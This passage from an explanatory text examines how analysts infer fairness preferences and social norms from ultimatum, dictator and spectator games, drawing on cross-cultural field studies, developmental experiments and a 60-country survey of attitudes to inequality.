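In the ultimatum game, the analyst has to infer what the proposer expects as well as what she wants. Suppose two proposers each offer $4 of $10. One cares only about money and thinks responders are likely to reject low offers. The other has a β of 0.3 and thinks responders are less likely to reject them. Each value in the table is the utility of an accepted offer multiplied by the proposer's estimate of the chance of acceptance. A refusal scores zero.

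| Offer | Acceptance expected by the selfish proposer | Her expected utility | Acceptance expected by the fair-minded proposer | Her expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3 | 50% | 3.50 | 85% | 4.93 |
| $4 | 90% | 5.40 | 95% | 5.13 |
| $5 | 100% | 5.00 | 100% | 5.00 |

The selfish proposer and the fair-minded proposer both do best by offering $4, given their different beliefs. An analyst who assumed that everyone held the fair-minded proposer's beliefs would wrongly conclude that the selfish proposer cared about fairness, because a selfish proposer with those beliefs would have offered only $3.

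Analysts sometimes avoid the problem by assuming that proposers know the true chance of refusal. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, drop that assumption and let each player choose the best strategy given beliefs that may be wrong, since people who meet once and anonymously have little chance to form accurate ones. This is more realistic, but it means that an offer alone no longer identifies a preference. Researchers can address this by removing the veto, as Forsythe and colleagues did, or by asking people what they expect, as Stanley and colleagues did by collecting predictions separately from choices. Stanley and colleagues found no significant correlation between participants' own preferences and those they expected in others, so an analyst cannot safely fill in missing beliefs by assuming that generous people expect generosity.

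Responders' motives are also ambiguous, even though responders never have to guess whether an offer will be accepted. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe assume that each player has some dislike of earning less than the other player, which they call spite, and some moral concern, which is the weight she puts on what she would earn if the other player also used her strategy. Someone who would offer $2 but refuse anything below $4 would earn nothing against someone with the same strategy, and this counts more against the strategy the more moral concern she has.

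In the model, a player with no spite never refuses a positive offer, however strong her moral concern. If she has even a little spite, stronger moral concern raises the minimum offer she will accept. The same minimum can therefore come from strong spite with moderate moral concern, or from mild spite with strong moral concern. When Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe applied the model to parameters estimated from another experiment, it predicted two types of people who refuse low offers. As dictators, whose offers cannot be refused, one type would give nothing and the other a substantial share. The predicted minimums were lower than those in earlier experiments, so the researchers treat the exercise as qualitative. Still, it suggests that a refusal is poor evidence of a taste for fairness unless the analyst also knows how the responder divides money as a dictator.

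### Norms as causes that people share

So far the observer has explained each person's choices by that person's own preferences. A norm is a different kind of cause because it affects many people at once. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) use this difference to model how people infer norms. In their opening example, a visitor to a foreign cafeteria sees a diner carry a tray to a distant return point. The diner may enjoy returning trays, or may be following a rule.

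Watching several people helps, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the visitor thinks there is an even chance of a norm. If there is one, 80% of people return their trays, and if not, 30% still do because they want to. Each person is consistent from day to day. After one diner returns a tray, the probability of a norm is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. Seeing the same diner do it on two more days adds nothing, since someone who likes returning trays would do that anyway. But if three different diners return their trays, all three would have to like doing so if there were no norm. The probability of a norm therefore rises to 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.027), or 95%.

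Enforcement is also evidence of a norm. If the first diner returns a tray and the second leaves hers on the table, the probability of a norm is 43%. If someone then scolds the second diner, and such scolding is six times as likely where there is a norm, the probability rises to 82%, even though only one of the two diners complied.

Tan and Ong tested whether people reason like this by asking 200 participants in the United States about returning trays and about littering. Some participants estimated how likely people were to act in certain ways with and without a norm or a desire. Tan and Ong used these estimates to calibrate the model, then compared its predictions with other participants' judgements about whether a norm existed and what people wanted. The judgements changed as the model predicted. Participants thought a norm was less likely after someone broke it, and more likely again after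 a bystander objected.

They also compared three versions of the model. In one, norms change what people want and also affect their actions directly. In another, norms and desires affect actions separately, and in a third, norms affect actions only by changing desires. Participants' direct estimates favoured the version with both effects, and its conclusions had the highest average correlation with their judgements (0.94). But the margin was small, and in the tray scenario a model with desires and no norms did just as well. The littering scenario distinguished the models better, perhaps because a ban on littering more often conflicts with what people want. Many participants were already sure that the norms existed before they saw anyone act, so the experiment provides less evidence about how people discover an unfamiliar norm.

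When a group of proposers from the same community all offer half, a shared norm would explain the pattern more simply than dozens of separate tastes for equality. But the proposers may also share a belief that responders there refuse low offers, or they may have similar tastes. The pattern is evidence of a common cause, but the analyst needs other evidence to show that the cause is a norm. A bystander who pays to punish a low offer, as in the third-party punishment game, supplies some of that evidence. The records also need to show who belongs to which group, because if they mix two communities with different norms, a model that assumes one shared cause may not detect one.

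### Goals and errors

All of these inferences rest on an assumption about how people make mistakes. The softmax rule treats mistakes as random, with larger ones less likely. Sometimes an apparent mistake reflects a motive that the formula omits. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) gives an example from Falk and colleagues' work: responders accept an (8, 2) split more often when the proposer's only alternative was (10, 0) than when it was (5, 5). An analyst whose formula contains only final payoffs has to treat that difference as noise.

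Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a richer formula and more games cannot by themselves separate motives from mistakes. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that always produces the observed behaviour, whatever the reward function.

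A dictator who gives $3 of $10 may want that split and be good at getting what she wants. She may instead want nothing in particular and give $3 out of habit, or she may hate that split more than any other and reliably choose what she hates most. The three accounts predict exactly the same behaviour when each is extended to all her other choices. The right game let the analyst tell Dev and Elif apart, but no game can separate these three accounts.

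Under the softmax rule, reversing the signs of the temperature and of every weight in the utility function leaves every choice probability unchanged. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a kind person who usually picks what she prefers from a cruel person who usually picks what she likes less. Stanley and colleagues exclude the second reading by allowing only positive temperatures, which is a reasonable assumption but not one that their choice data support.

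Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. The habit account is among the simplest, since it has to describe only the behaviour. The reversed account is about as simple as the sensible one, because it just adds two minus signs. These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that what counts as reasonable is an open question. An analyst could choose a language in which the sensible account is the shortest, but she would then be assuming the answer.

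They conclude that any method needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation cannot supply. This matters even for ordinary results. In Stanley and colleagues' experiment, about one in nine choosers had a negative weight on their own payoff, which the researchers interpret as masochism or self-sacrifice. A student who kept misreading the screen, or found it funny to lose, could have made the same choices. The experiment's comprehension and attention checks make misreading less likely, but they are evidence from outside the choices.

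*Human irrationality* (2021), a study of how robots might infer rewards, gives a more optimistic view of modelling people's errors. It finds that wrongly assuming people are rational can lead to worse conclusions than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. But when the model of their errors is correct, the errors provide information about their preferences. For example, if Dev never made mistakes, he would always choose (7, 4) over (8, 2), which would reveal that he prefers it but not by how much. If he chooses it 55% of the time and the analyst knows his temperature, she can infer that he prefers it only slightly.

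The analyst still needs a source for the model of errors. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share some assumptions that a learning system could use. Comprehension tests before a game rely on one of these assumptions. If a player can say what each person would take home from a gift of $3, and then gives $3, most people would accept that she meant to give it. They would be less likely to agree about a proposer who offers half because she fears a refusal, in a place where refusals almost never happen. She could be making a mistake or following a sensible local habit.

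## Experiments in small-scale societies

At first, nearly everyone who played these games was a university student, and students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo all bargained in much the same way, so economists had little reason to think about local habits. In 1996, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich reported on ultimatum games among the Machiguenga, slash-and-burn farmers in the Peruvian Amazon. Their average offer was 26% of the money and their most common offer was 15%, yet responders refused only one offer in 21. Graduate students in Los Angeles who followed the same procedure offered 48% on average.

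In *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) describe how twelve field researchers then took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. There, 564 pairs of anonymous players divided the equivalent of a day's wages or more. The paper reports that average offers ranged from 26% to 58%, though its detailed results, some of which appear below, differ from that range by one percentage point at each end.

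| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | Responders saw only invented offers |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma, Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 |

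Refusal rates varied by society as well as by the size of the offer. Tsimane responders accepted every offer of 30% or less, though nearly half of the offers they received were that low. The Hadza refused nine of the 21 offers that were 20% or less. The Au and the Gnau refused offers above half about as often as offers below half.

To test whether proposers were generous only because they feared refusal, Henrich and colleagues used each society's refusals to work out which offer would have earned a proposer the most money. In most societies where they could do this, proposers offered clearly more than that amount. A dislike of risk doesn't explain the excess, because even the Shona of Zimbabwe, the least extreme case, would have had to value a 50% chance of $9 at four cents. Pessimism could account for it, since proposers behaved as if the highest offer anyone might refuse would certainly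 be refused, and offered slightly more. But fear of refusal cannot explain the results of the dictator game, which three of the societies also played, because recipients in that game cannot refuse. The Orma gave 31% on average, the Tsimane 32% and the Hadza 20%, and few or no players kept everything, which is the most common choice among students.

### Markets and cooperation

To find what predicted a society's average offer, Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people depended on cooperation outside the immediate family, and by an index of market integration that combined trade, settlement size and political complexity. For several of the rankings, the field researchers stood in a line and swapped places with their neighbours until nobody needed to move. Average offers rose with both measures, which together accounted for 47% of the variance in average offers. One suggested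 reason is that people who often deal with strangers in markets learn to expect cooperation from them.

The pattern has exceptions. Barrett and Haley, in *Economic Game Behavior Among the Shuar*, point out that the Aché and the Achuar live in small groups with little market trade, like the Machiguenga, but made offers close to an even split. The theory largely accounts for the Aché, since they rank high on cooperation and the fitted equation predicts an average offer of about 45%. The Achuar are harder to explain. They live alongside the Quichua in Ecuador and intermarry with them, and the two peoples have almost the same rankings, so the equation predicts about 31% for both. The Achuar offered 43% and the Quichua 25%, even though the researcher had paired players from the two groups at random, so both faced the same chance of refusal.

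The link did not hold reliably within societies either. In six of them, people who worked for wages offered no more than their neighbours, although among the Orma they did offer more. Membership of a society accounted for only about 12% of the variance in individual offers. Knowing that a proposer is Tsimane helps predict her offer, but much less than the differences between the societies' averages suggest.

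*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010) used a better measure of trade, replacing the earlier rankings with the share of calories that people bought. It again found more fairness where people bought more of their food, and it also found more punishment in larger communities. Neither study shows whether markets or fairness came first, since fair dealing may help markets to grow.

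### Uneven procedures and a second round

Critics of the first round complained that the researchers had run the experiment in different ways. Some researchers told players that the money belonged to the proposer, and others said it belonged to the pair. Some gathered everyone in one place, while others went from house to house. In Lamalera, the researcher used packs of cigarettes so that the game would not look like gambling, set the stake at ten days' wages, and showed responders only offers he had made up.

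Henrich and colleagues later attributed the generous Aché offers to the group's habit of sharing meat. That may well be right, but the researcher had explained the game to the Aché by comparing it to the way they share out the fat of animals they have hunted, so the instructions had already suggested the connection.

Henrich and colleagues reply that large differences between groups appeared even when the same researcher used the same script, as with the Achuar and the Quichua. They add that most such changes in procedure hardly affect students. This second reply is weaker than the first, because they also cite experiments in which a change of framing strongly affected cooperation among Japanese students but had no such effect on Americans. A detail that makes no difference to students in Pittsburgh could therefore still affect how people play in Papua New Guinea.

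The first round also produced few refusals, so the researchers had to guess what responders would have accepted. *Homo Æqualis* (Barr, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) reports a second round that addressed both problems. The researchers used the strategy method to learn what responders would accept, and also ran the dictator game and the third-party punishment game. They used one set of neutral scripts and checked the translations by having independent translators put them back into English. They invited adults at random, and few stayed away. The stake at every site was close to a day's wage, in ten coins or notes.

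The second round also covered 15 societies, but only the Hadza, the Tsimane and the Au took part in both rounds. The new groups included wage workers in Accra, students at Emory University and residents of rural Missouri. There were 420 dictators, 428 proposers and 424 responders, and about 360 people played each of the two decision-making roles in the punishment game.

Behaviour still varied widely under the tighter procedures. Average dictator offers ranged from 26% among the Hadza and the Tsimane to 47% in rural Missouri and among the Sanquianga, who fish on the coast of Colombia. Average ultimatum offers ranged from 25% among the Maragoli of Kenya to 51% among the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea. The Emory students gave an average of 32% as dictators, less than every group except the Hadza and the Tsimane, and 15 percentage points less than the rural Missourians. The full range across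 groups was 21 points, so labelling both samples "American" hides a large difference. According to *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), people in every population were to some extent willing to pay to punish unequal behaviour.

### Can one number describe a society?

Barr and colleagues asked whether all this variation between societies could come from how much each one dislikes inequality. If so, a society's offers in the dictator game should predict how its people behave in every other role.

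In their utility function, a player gains from her own share of the stake and loses from the variance of all the players' shares. With two players this becomes

U = own share − (k/4) × (gap between the shares)²

where k measures the dislike of inequality. (Barr and colleagues call it α, but here it covers being ahead as well as being behind.) A dictator's best gift is 1/2 − 1/(2k) of the stake, or nothing if k is below 1.

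In Accra, for example, dictators gave 42% on average, which implies a k of 6.25. Putting that value into the model's equations for the other roles gives the predictions below.

| Average in Accra | Predicted from dictator offers | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ultimatum offer | 42% | 44% |
| Lowest offer that responders accept | 29% | 13% |
| Highest offer that responders accept | 87% | 88% |
| Offer in the punishment game | 38% | 28% |
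| Lowest offer that outsiders leave unpunished | 34% | 26% |

The model's match with the data is most surprising for the highest acceptable offer. With a k of 6.25, a responder offered $9 of $10 scores 0.9 − 1.56 × 0.64, or about −0.10. A refusal scores zero, so she turns down the $9, though she would accept $8. The model therefore predicts refusals of both low and high offers, called a U-shaped pattern, but only in societies where dictators give a lot. This fits the data. In five societies, including the Hadza and the Tsimane, responders accepted every offer above some minimum, up to the full stake, and refusals of high offers were concentrated in societies where dictators were generous. Like the Fehr–Schmidt formula, the standard models of reciprocity cannot produce refusals of high offers, since a responder offered $9 has no unkindness to punish.

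Ultimatum offers also fitted the model. Across societies, they rose one for one with dictator offers. Among people who played both games, those who had given at least 20% as dictators offered about the same when the responder could refuse, while those who had given nothing or 10% raised their offers by an average of 23 percentage points. The model implies roughly this pattern, because the threat of refusal should change only the offers of people who care little about equality. But the players made both decisions in one session, with the dictator game first, so some may have repeated their first offer.

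Barr and colleagues conclude that inequality aversion is the main motive in these games, and that societies differ mostly in how strong it is. But their standard was lenient, because they counted a prediction as wrong only if a society's averages differed significantly from it. With about 30 people in each role, even a 16-point error in predicting Accra's lowest acceptable offer did not count as wrong.

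### Where the single number fails

The model's predictions were least accurate for responses to low offers. A society's dictator offers showed no apparent relationship to the lowest offers its responders would accept. Responders in most societies accepted lower offers than the model predicted, but the Gusii of Kenya were an exception. The model predicted from their dictator offers that Gusii responders would accept a minimum of about 22%, but their actual minimum averaged 38%. Gusii third parties were also more willing to punish than predicted.

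Barr and colleagues propose that most societies disapprove of vengeance and that the Gusii approve of it. A concern for the total payoff could also explain why most people put up with low offers, since refusals and fines destroy money, but it would imply that the Gusii like destroying money. Barr and colleagues had separate evidence of an attitude toward vengeance only for the Yasawa of Fiji, who dislike it, so for the other societies their proposal mostly labels behavior that the model doesn't explain.

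The model also assumes that players know each other's preferences. If they did, no proposer would make an offer that someone refuses or punishes. Barr and colleagues matched every offer with every stated plan from the same society and found that 14% of the matches in the ultimatum game ended in refusal and 30% of those in the punishment game ended in a fine. This is probably because people within a society differ in ways that an average hides, so they have to guess whom they are facing.

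Among the Maragoli, responders refused the offer in half of the ultimatum games. Proposers offered less when the responder could refuse than when she could not, and most of those who cut their offers earned nothing. The researcher reported that the sessions were very long and that some players had become angry. Barr and colleagues also note that the community had just been through a severe drought and that AIDS had widowed almost 30% of the people sampled. They suggest that the community's norms may have been unsettled at the time. If so, the experiment measured the Maragoli in an unusual year, which could not be detected from that year's data alone.

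Eight Sursurunga responders refused an even split, which the model rules out for any k. Two of them seem to have misunderstood the task. Four others demanded the entire stake and said afterwards that they wanted "all or nothing". Their neighbours knew them as difficult people who might retaliate with sorcery. Barr and colleagues suspect that the four gave up money to maintain this reputation, which economists call costly signalling. Since the game was anonymous, this would work only if they or the proposers who lost money told people about it later.

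### What the players thought they were playing

The sorcerers' reputations were part of village life, not the rules of the game. Some researchers think that life outside the game influences most play in this way, because people given an odd task by a visitor look for something familiar that it resembles and act accordingly. If so, the same $5 offer could mean different things in two places.

Barr and colleagues attribute the refusal of generous offers to a strong dislike of inequality, but Henrich and colleagues had already given another explanation for the Au and the Gnau. In Au and Gnau villages, people gain status by giving. Anyone who accepts a gift, even an unrequested one, owes a return that the giver may demand at an inconvenient time or in an inconvenient form, such as political support. People therefore have reason to refuse very large gifts. Both explanations predict that an Au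 responder may refuse $9, but they differ when she divides money between two strangers. If she dislikes inequality, she should avoid it there too, whereas fear of debt would give her no reason to, since she isn't accepting a gift.

The Orma provide better evidence, because the researcher could check the comparison against a second game. They played a public goods game, in which each player may put money into a common pot that the experimenter increases and then divides equally. They recognised it at once as a *harambee*, a village collection for something like a school or a road, and gave 58% of their money on average. Richer households are expected to give more to a real *harambee*, and richer players did give more in the game. Wealth did not predict their offers in the ultimatum game, which they did not associate with a *harambee*. If the Orma were simply generous, or if wealth made them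 so, that generosity should have affected both games.

In a commentary published with Henrich and colleagues' paper, the economist Ken Binmore accepts that players start from whatever norm the framing brings to mind. He argues that they then adapt with experience, and that most students end up contributing nothing in repeated public goods games. In his view, behavior in a single round reflects a habit from outside the game and is a poor guide to what people will do once they know the game well.

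In 2007 the anthropologist Lee Cronk published a test of framing in which Maasai men in Kenya played the trust game. In half of the games, he told them that it was an *osotua* game, but the rules and the money were the same. *Osotua* is a Maasai tradition of gifts between partners who help each other in times of need and show restraint in what they ask for. In the *osotua* games, first players sent less and expected less back, and second players returned less. A natural reading is that nobody was in need, so a modest transfer was proper. A formula fitted to the amounts would instead imply, less plausibly, that a word for a close and respected bond had made people less trusting.

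Anonymity creates a related difficulty. *The Psychologist* reports that John Tooby, an evolutionary psychologist, had doubts because our ancestors lived in small groups where everybody knew each other and would almost never have punished anyone anonymously. The Hadza made some of the lowest offers in both rounds of these anonymous games, yet they share food very widely. Henrich and colleagues explain that they share partly from fear of gossip and exclusion, and that some hunters wait until dark to sneak meat into camp. PsyPost's *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers* describes a more recent study in which Hadza players secured equal shares by taking as well as by giving. An analyst who had only dictator games would see little giving and might wrongly expect unequal outcomes.

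Michael Gurven and Jeffrey Winking (2008) compared Tsimane people's choices in dictator, ultimatum and third-party punishment games with how the same people behaved in daily life, such as whether they shared food and joined in communal work. They found no consistent relationship. This is a serious problem for inferring a person's character from one anonymous decision. It is less of a problem for comparing societies, because averaging over a group removes much of the noise in individual choices.

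Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace ran a public goods game in 16 villages of one Indian people, the Pahari Korwa, and reported in 2011 that cooperation varied greatly between villages. Demographic differences, such as village size, helped explain this variation, so Lamba and Mace questioned whether differences between societies must reflect culture. Members of Henrich's team replied that culture does account for variation in the games. Lamba and Mace answered that researchers need to measure variation at several levels before attributing it to culture.

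In the first round of experiments, too, offers varied between communities within the same society. The best predictor of a Tsimane player's offer was the player's village, regardless of its size or distance from the market town. Offers averaged 40% in the largest Hadza camp and 27% in the smaller ones, even though people move freely between camps. Such differences could still be cultural, since villages can have their own customs, but a researcher who visits one village and labels the results "Tsimane" may be reporting a local custom. The same risk applied in the second round wherever players came from only a few communities.

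### How children come to follow local norms

*The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies* (Amir, Ahl and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 413 children aged 5 to 13 in the urban United States, Canada, Peru, rural Uganda and the Shuar communities of Ecuador. The children played games about fairness, trustworthiness, forgiveness and honesty. The researchers also asked 163 other children and 86 adults from the same communities what people ought to do, so they could compare behaviour with a separately measured injunctive norm.

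In the fairness game, a child used a wooden apparatus to accept or reject uneven divisions of candy between herself and another child. Young children in all five societies mostly chose whatever got them the most candy. From about the age of eight, their choices moved towards what their own community approved of, which in some places meant turning down an unfair advantage and among the Shuar meant not wasting candy. Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* quotes Dorsa Amir, who led the study, as saying that such behaviours "are the norm" rather than breaches of one.

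Without the adults' judgements, an analyst could easily have misread the Shuar children's choices. A 12-year-old who accepts an unequal split may be following a rule against waste, but the choice looks the same as a selfish six-year-old's, and the Fehr–Schmidt formula would give both children a low dislike of inequality. The evidence for what each community approves of is fairly limited, though, because it comes from 86 adults in five societies, or about 17 in each.

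Adults and children in all five societies agreed that people should forgive accidental mistakes. Katherine McAuliffe, whose laboratory ran the study, suggests in Boston College's *The emergence of cooperation* that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people want punishment by not offering forgiveness as an alternative. Honesty developed differently from fairness, since children often knew what was right before they consistently did it. Recording only their behaviour at those ages would therefore understate the norms they had learned.

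Earlier work had also found that some of this development was shared across societies and some was local. *Cultural specificity of human fairness* (Bownds, 2015) summarises a study of 866 pairs of children in seven societies. By middle childhood, children in all seven rejected divisions that gave them less than their partner, but children in only three came to reject divisions that gave them more. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, α (aversion to having less) appeared in every society, while β (aversion to having more) depended on where the child grew up. Applying a β fitted in one society to another is therefore riskier than doing the same with α.

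A separate project in eight societies also found that children begin to adopt the cooperative norms of the adults around them during a shared period of childhood, according to ASU News' *Choose the generous reward* (2019). The published study, *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity* (2020), links adults' generosity to what others in their society consider right.

These experiments do not establish who teaches the children. Children may copy adults or slightly older children, or respond to praise and scolding. Amir and colleagues compared children of different ages, which shows when behaviour comes to match the local norm but not why. McAuliffe's team is now working in four of the same countries to compare how much adults and other children influence a child's choices about fairness and trust.

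## Large samples across and within countries

The experiments in small-scale societies had about 30 people in each role, enough to estimate a group's average but too few to show how opinion divides across a country. Larger samples became possible when economists began adding decisions about real money to the Gallup World Poll, which interviews representative samples around the world. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports the first such experiment, in which more than 65,000 people in 60 countries divided money between two strangers. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026, but participants made the decisions between July 2018 and March 2019, according to the study's registration (AEA RCT Registry, *Fairness Across the World*, 2019).

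### Dividing $6 between two workers

Two people recruited online did a job for the researchers, who then assigned $6 to one of them and nothing to the other. Each respondent acted as a spectator for one pair and decided the workers' final pay. The spectator could leave the money where it was, move a quarter of it to the worker who had nothing, or split it equally. A computer assigned each spectator to one of three treatments, which differed in why one worker had the $6 and whether moving money cost anything.

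The researchers measured the inequality that each spectator left in place by dividing the difference between the two workers' pay by their total pay. With two people, this equals the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if one worker keeps everything, 0.5 for the middle option and 0 for an equal split. The averages in the table come from Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*.

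| Treatment | Why one worker had $6 | Possible final payments | Average Gini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luck | She won a lottery | $6 and $0, $4.50 and $1.50, or $3 and $3 | 0.366 |
| Merit | She was more productive | The same | 0.678 |
| Cost | She won a lottery | $6 and $0, $3.60 and $1.20, or $2 and $2 | 0.417 |

Spectators accepted nearly twice as much inequality when it came from performance as when it came from luck. The cost of redistribution had about a sixth of that effect, even though an equal split in the cost treatment destroyed $2 of the $6. Charness and Rabin had found that many students would accept inequality for a larger total. The general public seems to care less about the total, at least when the money belongs to other people and splitting it equally would destroy a third of it.

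### Why spectators reveal more about norms than dictators do

A dictator's choice mixes her view of what is fair with her wish for money. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, use a formula that keeps the two apart. Without its term for the total payoff, it reads:

U = y − β(y − m)² / (2X)

Here X is the sum to be divided, y is what the dictator keeps, and m is what she thinks is fair for her to keep. The weight β measures how much she cares about fairness relative to money (it is not Fehr and Schmidt's β). Her best choice is to keep m + X/β, or all of X if that amount exceeds X.

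Suppose Gita and Hugo each have $10 to divide. Gita thinks an equal split is fair and has a β of 5, so she keeps 5 + 10/5 = $7. Hugo did more of the work and thinks it is fair to keep $6. He has a β of 10, so he keeps 6 + 10/10 = $7. Their choices are identical, although they disagree about what is fair and Gita cares less about fairness. As spectators, they would have no money of their own at stake, so each would choose m. Gita would split the $10 equally, and Hugo would give $6 to the worker who had done more.

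An experiment with 15-year-olds in Norway, which Almås and colleagues also describe, shows that a dictator game can hide differences in people's views of fairness. As spectators, the teenagers decided whether to equalise the earnings of two people, one of whom had earned three times as much as the other. Those from families in the bottom fifth for both income and education were significantly more likely to equalise. In a dictator game, the same teenagers then divided money between themselves and a partner who had earned just as much, and family background made no difference to their choices. Under any of the usual views of fairness, an equal split is fair when both people have earned the same amount, so the second task measured only selfishness and could not reveal the difference found in the first.

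Belguise, Huang and Mo (2023), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, cite further evidence that people with a stake make self-serving choices and favour their own group. Spectators' choices are therefore closer to an injunctive norm than dictators' choices are, which also makes them an obvious candidate for guiding an AI system that divides other people's money. But they still reflect private opinions. Unlike Krupka and Weber's raters, these spectators were not asked what they thought other people would approve of, and a person can equalise earnings while believing that most people around her would not.

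### Egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians

Almås and colleagues sort people into three types. Egalitarians think that inequality is unfair whether it comes from luck or performance. Meritocrats accept it only when it comes from performance, and libertarians accept it in both cases. ("Libertarian" here describes a view about these two workers, and implies nothing about taxes or the state in general.)

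Each spectator made only one decision, so the researchers cannot tell which type a given spectator is. A spectator who lets the more productive worker keep $6 could be a meritocrat or a libertarian. But because spectators were assigned to treatments at random, the groups should have the same mix of types, and the researchers can estimate the shares by comparing them. Suppose 40% of a country's spectators accept inequality in the luck treatment and 75% accept it in the merit treatment. The 40% are libertarians, the 25% who equalise even in the merit treatment are egalitarians, and the remaining 35% must be meritocrats. This works only if almost nobody accepts inequality from luck while rejecting it from performance. That assumption seems safe, though a spectator who felt sorry for slow workers might be an exception.

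*The world's inequality paradox* (Rutar, 2026), a summary of the published paper, reports that 37% of people across the 60 countries were meritocrats, 37% libertarians and 27% egalitarians (the total is 101% because of rounding). The meritocratic share was highest in Canada (70%), followed by Australia (68%) and Italy (65%). The libertarian share was highest in China (71%), followed by Vietnam (64%) and Uganda (63%).

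Countries disagree mostly about luck. The table shows where some of the 60 countries ranked in the early results that Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) presented under the same title. A rank of 1 means that the country's spectators left the least inequality. Most countries had only about 330 spectators in each treatment, so small differences in rank mean little.

| Country | Rank when luck decided | Rank when performance decided |
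| --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | 1 | 9 |
| Canada | 2 | 42 |
| Egypt | 5 | 23 |
| United States | 28 | 57 |
| India | 58 | 36 |
| Vietnam | 59 | 60 |
| China | 60 | 58 |

Canadians equalised almost as readily as Norwegians after a lottery but were much more willing to reward performance. In China and India, whether luck or performance decided the earnings hardly changed spectators' choices, and the effect was smaller than anywhere else. Chinese spectators left a great deal of inequality in both treatments, while Indian spectators were close to the middle of the ranking when performance decided. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that majorities in both countries opposed redistributing gains that came from chance.

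The share of meritocrats rises with national income (the correlation is about 0.62), and Almås and colleagues suggest that meritocracy may be more a Western idea than a global one. That is a fair summary of the averages, but people in Egypt and Jordan accepted less inequality from luck than people in France or Switzerland, and Germany and Spain were in the more accepting half of the ranking. A developer who fitted one formula to WEIRD countries and another to all other countries would get several of them wrong.

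National reputations are also a poor guide. In an earlier comparison, the same team found about the same share of meritocrats in Norway and the United States, with more libertarians in the United States and more egalitarians in Norway. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, says in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that Norway "isn't an egalitarian country, it's a meritocratic country".

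People who share a view of fairness can still disagree about a real case, because outside an experiment nobody tells them what caused an inequality. Two meritocrats will divide a bonus differently if one thinks the top seller worked harder and the other thinks she was given the best territory. The poll also asked about such beliefs, and Almås and colleagues found that people around the world thought luck causes more inequality than merit does. In the early results, these beliefs were uncorrelated with the choices people made as spectators, so researchers need to measure both.

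### Do people in China accept luck, or avoid interfering?

A spectator who leaves the $6 and $0 split in place may think the lottery winner is entitled to the money, or may be unwilling to interfere. The experiment cannot separate these motives because doing nothing produces the most unequal outcome.

Belguise and colleagues tested the second explanation with students at elite universities in China and France. Half of the spectators started from a split of 12 coins for one worker and none for the other, and the rest started from 7 and 5. Someone who likes inequality should leave the first split alone but move coins to the winner in the second. Chinese students were more likely than French students to leave either split unchanged. Among the students who did change it, the Chinese gave more to the loser when luck had decided the winner than when merit had, and from the 12–0 split they moved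 about as many coins as the French.

The comparison among students who changed the split is weaker than it looks, because it excludes anyone who left the split alone out of a sincere belief that the result of a fair lottery should stand. Two other results suggest that this was not the usual motive. Someone with that belief would have kept a split of 12 and 0 as well as one of 7 and 5, but Chinese students were more likely to intervene when the starting split was very unequal, which suggests that they found it unfair. They also reacted as strongly as the French to cases where merit was mixed with unequal opportunity. Belguise and colleagues suspect that many Chinese students did not see such decisions as theirs to make. The children of workers and farmers left the split alone most often, while students whose families had closer ties to private business did not show this reluctance.

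Survey answers show the same pattern. *Inequality acceptance in China* (Urban, 2025) describes a study in which Chinese respondents, much like Americans, rated hard work and talent as much fairer sources of inequality than luck. But NHH's *Fair or Unfair?* reports that when adults divided money between two children, only 19% in Shanghai equalised fully, compared with 62% in Norway. Reluctance to interfere could explain some of that gap too. Tungodden raises another possibility, that "luck" may not mean the same thing everywhere, since some cultures see meaning in everything that happens.

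Suppose the budget assistant is working in Shanghai and the $1,000 has not yet been assigned to either colleague, so there is no starting split to respect. If Chinese spectators left the lottery winner's money alone only because they were reluctant to interfere, their choices don't show how the assistant should divide the budget. If they thought that luck creates a claim, drawing lots for the whole sum might be acceptable. An experiment with no default, in which the spectator has to hand out the money herself, would be more informative here.

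### Cooperation in 125 countries

The largest experiment of this kind measures cooperation rather than division. *Homo cooperans*, published in *Science* in 2026 by Armin Falk, Teodora Boneva, Peter Andre and Felix Chopra, reports the decisions of more than 100,000 people in 125 countries. The team's earlier working paper, *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), covers about 50,000 of these people and gives more detail on individual countries.

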